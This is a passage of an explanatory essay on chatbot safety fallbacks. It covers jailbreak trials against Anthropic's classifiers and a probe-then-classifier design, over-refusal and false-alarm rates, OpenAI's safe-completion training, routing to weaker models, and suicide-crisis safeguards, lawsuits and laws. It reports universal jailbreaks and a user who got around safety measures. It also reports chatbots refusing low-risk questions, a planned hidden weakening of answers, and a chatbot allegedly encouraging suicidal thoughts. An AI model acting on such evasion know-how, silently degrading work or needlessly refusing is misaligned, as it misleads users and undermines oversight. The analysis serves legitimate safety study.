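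People who adapt their methods are a harder test than a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public trial in February 2025, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a chatbot to answer eight questions it was meant to refuse. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

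The trial made attacks easier in two ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have repaired weaknesses as they appeared. On the other hand, participants had a reason to report what they found. A real attacker would keep a working method secret, so the company wouldn't know there was a weakness to repair.

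*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, whose main improvement is that it needs much less compute. It uses an exchange classifier that reads the reply together with the question, because some replies look harmless in isolation. To avoid running this classifier on every exchange, the system first uses a simple probe to check numbers that the main model has already computed while writing. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, and the final score combines the results of both.

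| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

By Cunningham and colleagues' own figures, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older system to 0.05% with the final one. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, which suggests a fall of almost nine-tenths. A fall of a third is still a good result, given that the final system uses more than 96% less compute.

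The evidence that the new system is harder to beat is weaker than the table may suggest. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but about one time in nine they would have found one or none by chance. No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme found some for the system in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

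### Most of the conversations a filter stops are harmless

A chatbot's filter can produce far more false trips than correct ones when dangerous conversations are rare. In an invented example, 10 of one million conversations are dangerous. A filter catches 95% of those 10 but also wrongly stops 0.4% of the rest, which is about 4,000 harmless conversations.

The filter catches 9.5 dangerous conversations on average. It also stops about 4,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones (0.4%), or about 420 for each dangerous conversation caught. If the developer cuts the false-trip rate to 0.05%, that falls to about 500 harmless conversations, or 53 for each dangerous one caught.

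Whether this is acceptable depends on the stakes and on what happens to those 4,000 people. Annoying 420 users to prevent one serious step towards a biological weapon seems clearly worth it. Banning them would be much harder to defend, so tripping the filter once should not be enough to close an account.

Requiring several trips helps less than it would if false trips were independent, because they cluster among certain users. If each harmless conversation had an independent 0.4% chance of tripping the filter, an innocent user would trip it three times in a row about once in 16 million sets of three conversations. But a toxicology student who asks about poisons every day may trip it many times, while most users never will. The burden therefore falls mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles the danger, including some who work on preventing it.

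### Partial answers

OpenAI has tried to make the fallback itself more useful. Yuan and colleagues call their method safe-completion training. It asks what a reply would enable someone to do, and relies less on guessing the user's intention. The model learns three responses:

1. It answers harmless requests in full.
2. If the details could be dangerous, it gives general information and leaves them out.
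3. If even a partial answer would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests a safe alternative.

During training, one score *s* measures how well a reply follows the safety policy and another, *h*, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. Some invented scores show the effect:

| Reply | *s* | *h* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
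| Full dangerous instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a useful alternative | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

A dangerous reply earns nothing however helpful it is, and a useful refusal earns more than a bare one. The reply in the last row earns the most, because multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a small violation. The reward therefore does not set a hard limit as an aircraft's safe set does. How much this matters depends on how severely the graders score minor violations.

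OpenAI trained one model with refusal training and another with safe-completion training, keeping everything else the same. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 87% of the refusal-trained model's replies safe and 90% of the safe-completion model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, OpenAI's automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's, which had the new training. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method. That comparison showed no gain in safety on openly malicious requests, and a slight decline on those about crime and other wrongdoing.

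Other researchers take the more cautious approach of improving the wording of refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes, to steer refusals towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Switching to a less capable model

As another fallback, Anthropic's own apps normally send a flagged request to an older or less capable model and notify the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe this arrangement as of October 2026.

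| Flagged request | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking techniques | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could help with weapons | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Some work on building advanced AI | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |

This resembles the Simplex design for aircraft, in which a more trusted backup stands behind a more capable primary system. Here, though, the backup is trusted because its abilities are limited, not because of a proof. It also has its own filters and may refuse as well. In most of the 4,000 harmless conversations in the invented example, users would get a somewhat worse answer instead of none. This is why Anthropic can make the filters on its strongest models deliberately broad. It still advises professional biologists against using Fable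 5.1 for research, because so many of their questions would trip the filter.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a switch to the weaker model without typing anything suspicious. The weaker model then stays for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the flagged message is still in the conversation, switching back may trigger the classifiers again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

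Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the private reasoning of Opus 5 and 5.5 outright, without providing a substitute answer. It also charges for some refusals, including those in biology, to discourage coordinated attacks on its filters. Users can therefore pay for harmless requests that the filters block by mistake, although Anthropic says it charges in the categories where such mistakes are rarest.

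Vetting users partly makes up for a filter's inability to detect intent, because a biologist's identity is better evidence of intent than the wording of a question. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits in certain fields. Vetting doesn't help an independent researcher who can't pass it, and someone with a stolen account could bypass it.

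Developers who connect their own software to the models have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise they receive a refusal with no answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says this complicated independent tests of Fable 5. Testers could count a blocked question as a failure or let the weaker model answer it, and the two choices measure different things.

One of Fable 5's safeguards was at first invisible to users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's original plan to make the model less effective at developing advanced language models, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The change was clearly right, because a secretly weakened answer is the opposite of a fail-silent output and gives the user no reason to look for a better one.

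### When a refusal may harm the user

When a safeguard wrongly blocks an answer to a question about weapons, the worst result is usually an unhelpful reply. In a suicidal crisis, as with an insulin pump, both acting and not acting can cause harm. Someone who has told nobody else may feel rejected and stop looking for help if the chatbot says only that it can't discuss the subject. If the chatbot instead carries on as usual, it may deepen the person's despair or provide dangerous information.

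Several fallbacks exist between these extremes. The chatbot can show a fixed message with a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, or keep talking supportively while encouraging the person to contact someone. The company can also pass the conversation to a different model or a human.

In 2025, McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND tested which questions about suicide three chatbots would answer. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of 30 questions, and the researchers put each one to each chatbot 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest risk category. In the next category down, ChatGPT answered 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. But Gemini was also the most likely to decline low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics that a worried relative or a student might need.

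These were single, explicit questions. Moore and colleagues tested less obvious warning signs the same year. In one of their prompts, a user mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question about bridges. Several chatbots, including some sold for therapy, just answered the question. A filter that looks for forbidden words would miss this warning sign, because each sentence is harmless on its own and only the combination is worrying.

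The models in both studies are now old, and developers have changed their products since. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. This is a serious weakness, because a person in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. The following month, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to a slower reasoning model. This fallback is a more capable model, whereas requests about hacking or biology go to a weaker one. A weaker model would be more likely to give a careless reply, which is the danger in a crisis.

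In October 2025, OpenAI reported that in its own tests, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were difficult. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts often disagree about whether a reply is acceptable, no classifier can separate acceptable from unacceptable replies exactly, and part of the remaining 9% may also reflect disagreement.

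OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million at the time, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 1,500 of every million users would show such signs. The hypothetical filter described earlier would find 1,425 of them and wrongly flag about 4,000 others. Because the signs are relatively common, that is fewer than three false alarms for each correct detection, compared with 420 in the earlier example. A false alarm also does very little harm if the fallback is a kind sentence and a phone number. Developers can therefore make a crisis monitor much more sensitive than a weapons filter.

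Stronger fallbacks require more certainty before they are used. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that can notify parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, after trained staff have reviewed the case. Human review is worth the delay because a mistaken notice could damage the teenager's trust or expose them to a parent who is part of the problem.

If a person spent 20 minutes on each of 1.2 million such conversations a week, the work would take 400,000 hours, or 10,000 full-time staff. If software could select the most urgent 1%, 100 people would be enough. But the software would then decide who gets help, and its most serious errors would be the urgent conversations it failed to select.

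### Lawsuits and companion chatbot laws

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safety measures.

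If the claim about the flags is correct, the case resembles that of Knight Capital, which had a limit on the size of an account's position but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. OpenAI's defence raises a separate problem, because a message that has failed to change a conversation dozens of times is unlikely to work the next time. A better design would escalate after the safeguard trips repeatedly, for example to a more careful model and then to a trained person.

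Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. She claimed that its chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional relationship and failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the claims were true. By then, Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. This was the same kind of fallback as withdrawing Tay, but limited to one group. Some of these users had become attached to the characters, and an abrupt end might itself have harmed a vulnerable teenager, so the company was sensible to phase in the ban over several weeks with shrinking time limits.

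California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and exempts, among others, those used only for customer service. An operator may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm from reaching the user. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish it. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

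New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Both laws require the referral as a minimum fallback and leave most of the remaining design to the company, including whether the chatbot should continue the conversation after giving the number. This flexibility is reasonable while there is so little evidence, but a company could comply with a fixed message that users quickly learn to ignore.

From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The count will show how often the monitors are triggered, but not how many people in danger they missed or whether anyone called a crisis line. To find that out, researchers would need to follow up with consenting users, including some the monitors never flagged.
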